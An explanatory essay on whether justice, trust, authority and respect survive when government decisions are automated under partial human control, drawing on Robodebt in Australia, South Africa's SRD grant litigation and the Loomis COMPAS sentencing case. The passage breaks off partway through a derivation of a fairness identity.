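# Justice, trust, authority and respect when machines govern under partial human control

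## Four concepts and the degrees of human control

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make, or help make, decisions about people. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) lists university admissions, pre-trial detention, the screening of employees, immigration and healthcare among its uses. People usually keep partial control, which means that they set, advise on, approve, review or correct a machine's decisions without making each one themselves. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how this arrangement affects four ideas that people have long used to judge those with power over them: justice, trust, authority and respect.

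A woman applies for housing benefit. An official reads her form, finds that her income is slightly over the limit, and writes to refuse her. A year later she applies again with the same figures, and this time a computer checks them against the limit and sends the letter. The rule and the result are the same, and the second refusal may be just as correct as the first. But the first time, she could have gone to the counter and explained that the extra income came from one week of overtime, and somebody there might have understood.

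But the official could have been tired, prejudiced or hungry, so it would be a mistake to compare the computer with an ideal official. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) cites evidence that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions, and evidence that delegation to machines can copy old biases, invade privacy and injure people's dignity.

### What each concept seems to need from a person

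Justice in outcome means that the right people get the benefit, which is different from everyone getting the same amount. Procedural justice means that someone reaches a decision fairly, whatever the result. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) treats the choice of criteria as itself a judgement about justice. It says deciders should disclose those criteria as far as possible and let the people affected give their opinions and challenge errors. A computer system can come with published criteria as easily as an office can. Providing a hearing is harder, because a hearing seems to need a listener whose mind the applicant's words could change, and a comment box only collects those words.

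Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. People rely on alarm clocks, but when one breaks they feel disappointed, not betrayed. Annette Baier, whose account shaped the later debate, argued that betrayal is a fitting response when we counted on someone to act out of good will towards us and they let us down. Her critics reply that people trust strangers without presuming good will, and some propose moral integrity as the extra factor instead. It is not obvious that a benefits computer has either good will or moral integrity.

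Practical authority is the standing to give directives that others have a duty to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) contrasts it with the theoretical authority of a doctor, whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something. Whoever claims practical authority claims a right to obedience, and the duty to obey comes from the source of the directive, whatever its content. Joseph Raz's influential theory adds that the directive displaces some of the subject's own reasons. The philosopher Adams observes that commanding someone signals that a demand for deference is justified, and that between most people it is not. A refusal is a command only in a weak sense, because it mostly withholds something. A letter telling the woman to repay March's benefit by the 14th is fully a command, and a claim to be obeyed seems to require someone to make it.

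Respect here means what Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which is giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to treat them. Unlike admiration, it is not something the applicant has to earn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) says that the one who respects is typically a person, a conscious being who can answer for failing to do so. It also allows that laws, rules and institutions can express respect, as laws against torture do, or disrespect, as slavery does. In a weaker sense that concerns only behaviour, drivers respect a speed limit, and a computer could respect the woman's legal rights. Recognition respect also depends on why she is treated as she is.

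### Applying, being satisfied, seeming satisfied

The claim that these concepts "remain meaningful" when machines decide can mean that the concepts still apply, that the decision satisfies them, or that people perceive it as satisfying them. The first two meanings are easy to confuse. Justice does not apply to a hailstorm that flattens a crop, but it does apply to a thief who takes the crop, and the thief acts unjustly. If the computer's refusal resembles the hailstorm, no improvement to the computer will make the refusal just, and any complaint has to go to whoever put the computer there. If it resembles the theft, better design might remove the injustice.

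People might believe that an AI system has authority over them, or act as if it did, whether or not it does. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) leaves open whether an AI system could ever have authority over a person, noting that authority may require a capacity for moral responsibility that such systems arguably lack. Stone and Mittelstadt also separate belief from fact when they discuss legitimacy, the quality that entitles someone to exercise power over others. Much social science follows Max Weber and measures whether the public believes that a power is legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt expect this belief to be an especially poor guide to the legitimacy of automated systems, because people stop questioning systems they use every day, computation seems objective, and many systems are proprietary, so the public cannot look inside them. They still give public belief some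 weight, because institutions that need public support will change their conduct to keep it.

In the housing case, the answers can all differ. If the woman really is over the limit and the limit is defensible, justice in outcome applies and is satisfied. If the agency also offers no way to challenge the rule, procedural justice applies and fails. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case of this combination, in which benefit classifications are correct but the people affected cannot meaningfully contest them. If the letter is courteous and arrives within the hour, the woman may still think the process fair and tell a survey that she trusts the system. Whether "trust" is the right word depends on whether a benefits computer can betray anyone. If it cannot, she merely relies on it, and the survey has recorded a perception of trust where none exists.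 She could also perceive unfairness where there is none, for example if a scrupulous official hears her out and she leaves convinced that he had already made up his mind.

A correct refusal also does not settle who was entitled to issue it. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of an excellent investor who would manage a spendthrift friend's money better than the friend does, but has no right to take it over. They therefore separate the question of who may hold a power from how the holder uses it and for what ends. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues from administrative law that accuracy is necessary but not enough, and that agencies must also give reasons, allow participation and submit to review. On Stone and Mittelstadt's scheme, those requirements mostly concern how an agency uses power, so an agency could meet all of them and still owe the woman an explanation of who was entitled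 to refuse her.

### Rules, scores and language models

The computer in the housing case applied a fixed rule that refused anyone whose weekly income exceeded the limit. People wrote every condition, and an official could do the same calculation on paper. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, contrasts direct instructions like these with indirect ones, which tell a system to learn from data and in effect write its own instructions.

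Developers usually produce a statistical score by training a system on records of past claims. The system finds which combinations of features went with, say, overpayment, and then gives each new applicant a number. That number is based on how people with similar records turned out, so it does not establish what this woman did. Someone must also choose the cut-off above which the agency acts. A lower cut-off misses fewer overpayments but flags more honest claimants, and Stone and Mittelstadt argue that reasonable people will disagree about such trade-offs. They add that the outside experts who build these systems often make these choices, and so make policy, without any process that would entitle them to.

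A language model is a mathematical model of text that developers train to predict the next fragment of a word, and then usually train further to follow instructions. Unlike the income rule, it could process the woman's letter about her overtime and write a reply. Lazar points out that nobody can formally guarantee what a model this complex will do. He also describes how developers train models against written principles that overlap and conflict, which leaves the model to do much of the interpreting. An agency that gave a model its housing regulations would leave it similar room to interpret them. The model's reply might also have every outward sign of attention, so the woman's impression of having had a hearing would be weaker evidence that she had one.

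### How much control people keep

At the low end of the scale, people write the rules and leave every case to the machine. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, count this as a form of control over a running system, rather than just design, only where people can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits they set.

At the next level up in human control, people hear appeals. The refusal takes effect, and an official looks at it if the woman objects. Baum and Laux's nearest category is periodic review, in which people study past decisions and adjust the system for later ones. Unlike periodic review, an appeal can undo a particular refusal, but only for applicants who know they can appeal and have the time and nerve to do it.

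At a higher level of control, an official must approve each output before it takes effect. Baum and Laux's main distinction is between this required approval and a power of veto. Required approval is a "gate", since no refusal goes out without it. A power of veto is a "switch": if the official has until midnight to stop the letter and does nothing, the letter goes out. The two can look alike on an organisation chart, but an official's sick leave halts the process only if approval is required.

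Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it becomes, so a gate guarantees only that someone gave approval. An official who approves four hundred refusals a day with the same keystroke may have examined none of them, even though each refusal requires that approval. This is nominal review, in which a human's approval is recorded but the machine's output gets little or no scrutiny. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) say in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a reviewer without the capacity or authority to contest an output provides the form of accountability without its substance.

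At the high end of human control, the official makes an "augmented decision", with the machine advising through a score or recommendation. How far the decision is the official's own depends on how the official formed the judgement. Baum and Laux contrast a radiologist, who looks at the scan and the patient's history as well as the software's flags, with a surgeon who sees the tissue through a digital overlay and could not have formed the same judgement without it. An official who reads the whole file and then checks the score is like the radiologist, while one who reads the file after seeing a red "high risk" banner is becoming more like the surgeon. The scale ranks formal arrangements, so a serious appeal tribunal may exercise more real control than a hurried official with the final say.

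Rule-makers already use these distinctions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Canada's directive on automated decision-making requires a human to make the final decision at its two highest levels of impact. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, and calls for effective human oversight of them. *AllotNet* (2026) presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid that may queue cases for human review but may not reject anyone on its own.

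### Whether the concepts survive delegation

On what might be called the institutional view, the four concepts still apply because they concern the people and organisations behind the machine. The agency refused the woman and used the computer to do it. Lazar makes the underlying claim that social relations between a person and a bot are, so far, reducible to relations with the people who design or deploy the bot. If a statute can express respect, a carefully written benefits program presumably can too. And the official at the counter was never free to waive the income limit out of good will.

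The words "so far" matter because Lazar holds that a system itself exercises power when its decisions materially affect people in ways that its makers and users cannot foresee and control. He thinks some language models already do this, but he does not conclude that they are morally responsible. He finds it "extremely unlikely" (*Automatic Authorities*, 2024) that a system governing in its own right could be a justified authority, because handing self-government to computer models fits badly with collective self-determination and with a society of equals. The institutional view is therefore most convincing for the fixed income rule, where some official can take responsibility for each condition, and least convincing for a language model interpreting the regulations. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a middle course in which AI systems can draw authority from a delegated mandate and correct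 procedure, but institutions must provide audits, oversight bodies and ways to challenge the systems because they cannot take part in justifying what they do.

The relational view holds that the concepts concern something between persons, which delegation breaks. Himma's *The Nature of Authority* (2024) argues this for authority. On his account, an authority's basic function is to tell people what to do, and this kind of communication requires each side to be aware of itself and of the other. An authority must also have ends and care about some of them, and simulating care is not enough. A machine without awareness or concern therefore could not issue an authoritative directive, however sensible its output. This conclusion is limited because Himma is analysing how people use the word, and he accepts that such truths change if the practice changes. A defender of the institutional view can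 also reply that the legislature did the telling and the computer only delivered the message. That reply works for a rule that somebody wrote, but less well for a pattern that a system found in old files.

Engin and colleagues base their version on answerability. Someone must bear responsibility for an exercise of public power, and others must be able to sanction, remove or overrule that person. They leave open whether human judgement is better. They claim that authorisation is "structurally a human relationship", and that a human must be present in the act of deciding where a decision involves fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. To the objection that humans wrote the rules, they answer that rules written beforehand cannot settle these decisions. A second AI system that checks the first lengthens the chain of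 authorisation without ending it in a person. They concede that machines can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and contest, but this improves what the system does without settling who answers for it.

It is less clear why the person accountable for a decision has to be present when it is made. Engin and colleagues themselves describe the older arrangement, in which a minister was personally responsible for every decision made under their authority. Ministers did not read the housing files, but a chain of officials, each of whom someone could name and question, connected the minister to the woman at the counter. The two views differ on whether a machine can take the last place in that chain.

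## Benefit debts and refusals decided by computer in Australia and South Africa

In the housing case, the computer had the woman's income right and applied the legal limit. If it had got either wrong, the refusal would have been plainly unjust, because the agency would have withheld a benefit the law gave her. Justice as the lawful and correct application of rules is about the least demanding idea of justice. Computers should be good at meeting this standard, because a program applies the same rule to every file. Australia and South Africa both built benefit systems that their own courts found did not meet it.

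A refusal is just in this sense only if the rule is valid, the program contains that rule and no other, and the facts about the applicant are true. The Australian program contained a rule that differed from the law. In South Africa, a judge found the rules invalid and many of the facts out of date. The government has appealed.

### How Robodebt produced a debt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the report of a public inquiry that ended in 2023, traces the idea to the department. The Minister for Social Services then put it forward as a budget measure, so the government was counting on the savings before the department sent the first letter.

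People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the law set their benefit fortnight by fortnight. The department matched these reports with tax office records of what each employer had paid a person over the year. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the computer divided the yearly income by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two figures differed, the system could raise a debt automatically.

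Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in a year by working for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. In the other 13 fortnights she has no work, claims benefit and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefit. The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Under a hypothetical benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, someone earning A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$50. The computer would therefore find an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and bill her for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

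The error is to treat an accurate yearly figure from the tax office, correctly averaged, as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. This works only for people with steady earnings, which people who move on and off benefits mostly don't have. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, makes this point in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) and adds that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

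Averaging also shows why consistency is a poor substitute for correctness. A man who earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year has the same yearly total as the woman in the example, so the computer would treat them alike even though the law would treat them differently.

Before raising a debt, the department wrote to the recipient and asked them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure, usually online. If they did not answer, or could not document what they had earned and when, the department used the average. Some had to find payslips from casual jobs they had left five years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* lists other obstacles, including letters that had no phone number during some periods. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* adds that the letters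 did not explain the basis of the debt, so people could not tell whether it was wrong. Someone who claims that another person owes them money normally has to prove it, but the department based its claim on an average and left the recipient to disprove it.

### How the scheme ended, and who answered for it

Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people decide the cases, and won. Community Legal Centres Australia reports numerous rulings against income averaging at the tribunal's first tier. The department did not take those losses to the higher tier, where the rulings would have been public. Each appeal corrected only one person's debt, and the department went on averaging everyone else's income. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* is by Carney, a former tribunal member who ruled against averaging in 2017.

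The scheme lost its legal basis in November 2019, in the Federal Court case *Amato v Commonwealth*. Deanna Amato had challenged a debt that the department calculated by averaging her income. The government conceded before trial, and the court declared, with both sides' consent, that no decision-maker could have been satisfied, on the information the department had, that she owed the money. The same month, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

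In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every averaged debt to zero. The settlement is usually valued at A$1.8 billion, which was mostly refunds and cancelled debts and included only A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

The Royal Commission found that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act. Prime Minister Albanese's statement on the day of publication, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, put the number of victims at more than 500,000. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. She considered the removal of "the human element" when the scheme was first automated a key factor in the harm. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for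 automated decision-making review body* quotes a related finding that the system was "extremely rigid", because the rules staff had coded would not change until a person changed them.

But Holmes criticised the people involved at least as harshly. *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a digest by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, quotes her preface as saying that people took little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and that dishonesty and collusion kept its lack of legal foundation hidden. She also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter.

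That commission reported on 11 March 2026. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officers of another department in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, during an investigation in 2017. The commission cleared the other four. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions made to its investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. Its inquiry covered particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, so it did not determine who was responsible for the scheme as a whole.

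Holmes had also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government agreed only to consider both. The Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation in late 2024. In March 2026, Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complained that April that nothing had changed. It described an assessment system in which even a tribunal can only order a new assessment, which the same system then decides.

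A narrower duty is due to start on 10 December 2026, when amendments to the Privacy Act will require organisations, including federal agencies, to say in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they automate. That would tell a benefit claimant that a computer was involved, but not how it reached her figure. Carney judges that the reforms so far protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons why governments build such systems.

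### Whether a computer's letter is a decision

The order in Amato's case assumed a decision-maker whom the evidence could satisfy or fail to satisfy. A year earlier, in the tax dispute *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, judges Kerr, Moshinsky and Derrington (2018) split two to one on whether there is a decision if no official has reached the conclusion stated in a letter.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The officer handling the request spoke to both men and typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. In the resulting letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 if he paid by a certain date, and described this as a payout figure that included interest. The officer never read the letter. Pintarich showed it to his bank,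 borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then told him that he still owed the interest, and eventually waived only part of it.

Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, agreed with Pintarich that the letter, read naturally, meant the payment would clear the whole debt. They still ruled against him because, in their view, a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process that reaches a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had not considered whether to waive the interest, and mistakenly believed he had no authority to waive so much, so he had made no decision. The two judges accepted that this might look unfair, but thought such mix-ups were unlikely to happen very often.

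Kerr, dissenting, doubted that such cases would stay rare. He accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process, but thought this might rapidly be becoming "an artefact of the past", since government departments already relied on computers for decisions in bulk. He proposed asking whether the officer had acted within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. He compared the case to an officer who dictates a letter and signs the typed copy without checking it for mistakes, when it contains one. Nobody would deny that this officer had made a decision. If an agency could disown a letter because of what its officer had privately thought, nobody could safely rely on official letters.

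On the majority's view, an agency may be able to withdraw a favourable notice that a computer produced. If a debt notice is not a decision either, then no one has decided that the recipient owes anything, which seems to help her. But the main Australian statute on judicial review lets people challenge decisions, so an agency might reply that she has nothing to challenge. *Pintarich* did not settle that point. Moshinsky and Derrington said that the cases on what is reviewable gave them little help, and they accepted that their test might not suit every context.

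Parliament can fill the gap by declaring that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision. Kerr cites a law on business names that does this, and Australian social security law has a similar provision. These provisions settle who is legally responsible for the output, but they cannot supply a missing mental process.

The majority's test fits the relational view of authority, on which a directive must come from a mind, and Kerr's fits the institutional view. Kerr's seems better for the public, because the majority's lets an agency keep the savings from automation while disclaiming its mistakes. But Kerr also relied on the fact that an officer with authority to waive the interest had deliberately caused the letter to go out, and he said that a tax demand from a dog catcher would not be a decision, whatever it looked like. His argument is therefore stronger for a form letter sent by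 a careless official than for a system that runs without any official's involvement.

### The South African grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for working-age adults with no income. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to roughly eight million people. In April 2022, new regulations made applications online-only. The South African Social Security Agency then checked each applicant against government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asked the applicant's bank how much money had come into the account that month. If the databases and the bank disagreed, the agency used the bank's figure.

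Two civil society groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules, and in January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria largely agreed with them. Twala's (2025) judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* is mostly about whether the checks measured what mattered under the law.

The bank check measured deposits, so once the income limit was R624 a month, a woman would fail it if her brother sent her R700 to hold for their mother. Twala held that "income" in the regulations means regular money from work or investments, and that "financial support" means regular support to which a person is entitled. Neither a single gift nor money held for a relative fits these definitions. The agency's own reports had called the bank check a blunt instrument. The databases also still listed people who had left a job or a course. Officials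 argued that applicants should keep their entries up to date. Twala called it absurd to put that duty on people applying for a poverty grant when the databases belonged to the government.

In Australia, the law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. In South Africa, it based them on whether an applicant had the means to support herself. Both are slow to establish, so officials substituted tests that computers could run at once on existing data. Australia's system took a twenty-sixth of a person's yearly pay, and South Africa's checked whether more than R624 had reached the applicant's account. Both governments then treated the results as if they settled the original legal questions.

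The appeal process could not fix much of this. An applicant had 90 days to appeal, again online, to a tribunal whose members the minister appointed. The regulations barred her from submitting anything she had not supplied with the application. If an old database entry showed her as employed, she could not send the tribunal a letter from the former employer. The people deciding appeals therefore had the same information as the computer. The groups behind the case say the tribunal rejected 99% of appeals (Roberts, 2026). Government lawyers conceded in court that the process was too narrow. Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) notes that the ruling requires appeals to admit new evidence.

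Twala agreed with the government on some points. He accepted that a programme of this size needs safeguards against fraud, and he found nothing wrong with the application form's questions about how people supported themselves. The National Treasury had argued that the bank check was the most reliable way to prove a person's income, and that without it the grant would go to people who did not need it. This is a serious argument when money is limited, but it is weaker as a defence of this particular check, because counting loans as income will also turn away people in need.

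The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal against the ruling on 25 August 2026 but had not given judgment by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the judges asked about people without phones or internet access, and that the government warned compliance could cost up to R139 billion a year. allAfrica's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces* (2026) gives a lower Treasury estimate, in which costs would rise from about R36 billion to R74 billion.

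### How much of the fall came from the computer

Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an opinion article on the case, says that 16 million people benefited at the grant's inception and 5.6 million by 2022, and attributes the fall to the new digital application process. Both figures come from the judgment, but the fall did not happen all at once. The 16 million is a count from the grant's early stages. Approvals had already fallen to 10.9 million by March 2022, just before the new regulations, and then fell to 5.6 million in April.

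The judgment attributes the drop in April to "stringent criteria for eligibility", and nobody in the case disputed this. The criteria included an income limit, which the April regulations cut from R595 to R350. The government raised it to R624 after another lawsuit. Twala does not say how much of the drop came from the limit and how much from the automated checks, but his figures allow a rough test.

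| | Income limit | Applications | Approvals | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | R595, used only on appeal | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | R350 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| March 2023 | R624 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |

Approvals halved between March and April because applications halved, while the share that succeeded stayed the same. Some people probably didn't apply because the limit had dropped, and others may have been unable to use the online form. The groups behind the case estimate that about 14% of eligible people lack the internet access to apply (SABC News, *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal*, 2026), but that could explain only a modest part of the fall. When the limit went up again, most of the applications came back, although the form was still online-only and the bank check still applied. The eligibility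 rules therefore probably explain more of the sudden drop than the automation does.

The last row of the table shows that a smaller share of applicants were approved in March 2023 than a year earlier, even though the income limit had risen. This would be expected if the bank and database checks were turning away eligible people, but it would also happen if more people with incomes above the limit had applied.

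The most direct estimate of wrongful refusals comes from a university research unit's report, which the applicants put before the court. It suggested that the system wrongly rejected 35% of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million people out of 13 million. The researchers inferred this from the age of the unemployment data, which was one to two years old, and from how often people in South Africa gain and lose jobs. They did not review refused cases. The report dates from October 2021, before the April rules, so it cannot explain the drop in 2022, but it suggests that outdated data was already keeping many people off the grant.

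### What the automation added

A lot supports the view that both episodes were human injustices and that the computers merely carried them out. In Australia, officials chose averaging, and one of them misled colleagues before Cabinet approved the scheme. Twala found that the South African checks were inaccurate and also that they served an ulterior purpose, which was to save money by keeping eligible people off the grant. Kelle Howson, a researcher at the Institute for Economic Justice, argues in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (2026) that officials added the barriers after the Treasury had fixed the budget, to fit the number of recipients to the money. She works for one of the litigants, the Treasury denies any such purpose, and the appeal court may take a different view. But if Howson and Twala are right, better software would not have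 solved the problem, because the errors produced the result the government wanted.

Income averaging also predated Robodebt. Scott Morrison, the minister who took the scheme to Cabinet, calls it a longstanding practice in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but officers had averaged incomes in some cases before 2015. Staff also used averages in the scheme's first year, when they still handled cases manually.

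Still, the same bad method did far more damage once it was automated. The department had been sending out about 20,000 of these letters a year, but by late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 a week. An officer who has time for a few cases a day will tend to pick those where something looks wrong, and may ring the employer before accusing anyone. When another letter costs almost nothing, an agency can send one because of a mismatch that an officer would have dismissed.

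This is also why the burden of proof moved to recipients. The department could not have collected payslips for half a million people, so it asked them to collect their own. This was a human choice rather than a technical requirement, because an agency could match data automatically and then investigate the mismatches itself. But doing so would have used up much of the saving that had justified the scheme.

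IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who takes the Royal Commission's basic message to be that "There should have been a human in the loop". A human check would often have helped with errors of fact. An officer looking at the file of the woman who worked for half the year would see 13 reports of zero income alongside an estimate of exactly A$1,000 every fortnight, and one call to her employer would clear it up. An official with the South African applicant's bank statement could ask her what the R700 was for.

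But the official must also be allowed to act on the answer. The agency read the regulations as counting the R700 as income whatever it was for, so an obedient official would have refused her too. The South African appeal tribunal was made up of people, but it could not consider new evidence. An Australian officer who believed that averaging was lawful could have checked every sum and still approved every false debt. To catch the error in the rule, someone had to compare the program with the statute and have the power to stop the program. Australian tribunal members made that comparison but could cancel only the debt in front of them. The Ombudsman's office could examine the whole scheme, but Wilson misled it.

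The simplicity of averaging eventually helped the Australian recipients, because anyone who learned that the department had divided a year's pay by 26 could show the mistake with payslips and a calculator.

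## A prison sentence and a secret risk score in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis could not recalculate the risk score in his file, as an Australian could with a robodebt. Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

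The judge, Scott Horne, ordered a background report, which included scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Northpointe designed this program to help corrections staff place and supervise offenders and plan their treatment. COMPAS uses information from a defendant's criminal file and an interview to compare the defendant with a group of people who have similar data. It then draws three bars, on a scale of one to ten, for the risk of offending before trial, of any reoffending and of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison.

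Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his history under supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six years in prison and five under supervision. This was an augmented decision, since Horne passed the sentence himself after considering the score.

### Why the court allowed the score

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and the case reached the state's Supreme Court. He argued that using the score denied him due process, the fair procedure that the US Constitution guarantees. He said that he could not check whether the score was accurate, that it described a group when his sentence should have been based on him as an individual, and that it took his sex into account.

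Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret. Loomis could see the three bars and 21 questions with the recorded answers, for example that police had arrested him 12 times, but not how COMPAS calculated the bars from the answers. David Thompson, an expert witness for the defence, said that the court did not know whether the program was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

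*SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (Wisconsin State Public Defender, 2016) reports that all seven justices ruled against Loomis. Bradley wrote the main opinion, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had relied on an earlier case in which a judge based a death sentence partly on information the defence never saw. Bradley replied that Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, so he could correct a wrong answer or argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

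That deals with mistakes in the answers, but not with mistakes in how COMPAS weighs them. If the formula gave too much weight to an early first arrest, the score could be wrong even if every answer were true, and Loomis would have found that very hard to show. Robodebt's error was also in the calculation, since the tax office's figures were accurate.

On the complaint about groups, Bradley accepted that a sentence decided by the score would raise a due process problem. She quoted the state's corrections department, which says that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a poor record under supervision will score medium or high for violence even without a violent offence. But she thought a score considered alongside other factors gave the judge fuller information about the individual. She also held that a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both men and women, and that Loomis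 had not shown that Horne relied on sex in sentencing him.

Horne had said at a later hearing that he would have passed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and Bradley concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. Horne's statement is fairly weak evidence, because a judge defending his own sentence has a reason to say this and nobody can rerun the hearing without the score.

The court did set limits. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every background report with a COMPAS score must now carry written warnings:

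- Northpointe keeps the weights secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, and cannot pick out a high-risk individual.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but an offender who can't be will probably go to prison. Horne had mentioned the score while ruling out probation. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the limits by writing that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson, in a separate opinion, would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also disclosed that the justices got few answers when they asked both sides'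 lawyers how COMPAS worked, and that the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief about it. The warnings are also hard to apply, because a judge who reads that a score may be unreliable, but not by how much, cannot tell how far to discount it.

### Two measures of fairness that conflict

The warning about minority offenders came out of a dispute that began seven weeks before the ruling, when the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the figures for 7,214 defendants. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 47.7% of white defendants and 28.0% of Black defendants low-risk.

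Northpointe answered that a high-risk label meant much the same for both groups. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), roughly 60% of people with that label went on to reoffend, whether they were Black or white. COMPAS does not use race as an input. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) says that the two sides disagreed mainly about which standard of fairness to apply. It explains that Northpointe's standard matters in court because, without it, a judge would have to interpret "high risk" differently for Black and white defendants. But a defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason to care about ProPublica's standard, which concerns his chance of being labeled high risk anyway.

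Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gap ProPublica had found follows directly from using a tool that meets Northpointe's standard on groups that reoffend at different rates. The reason is an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into two classes:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flags as high-risk.
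- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.

The formula can be derived from the reoffenders whom the tool flags, who make up p × (1−FNR) of the group. Multiplying that share by (1−PPV)/PPV gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged. The people wrongly flagged are all among the 1−p who do not reoffend, so dividing by 1−p gives the false positive rate.

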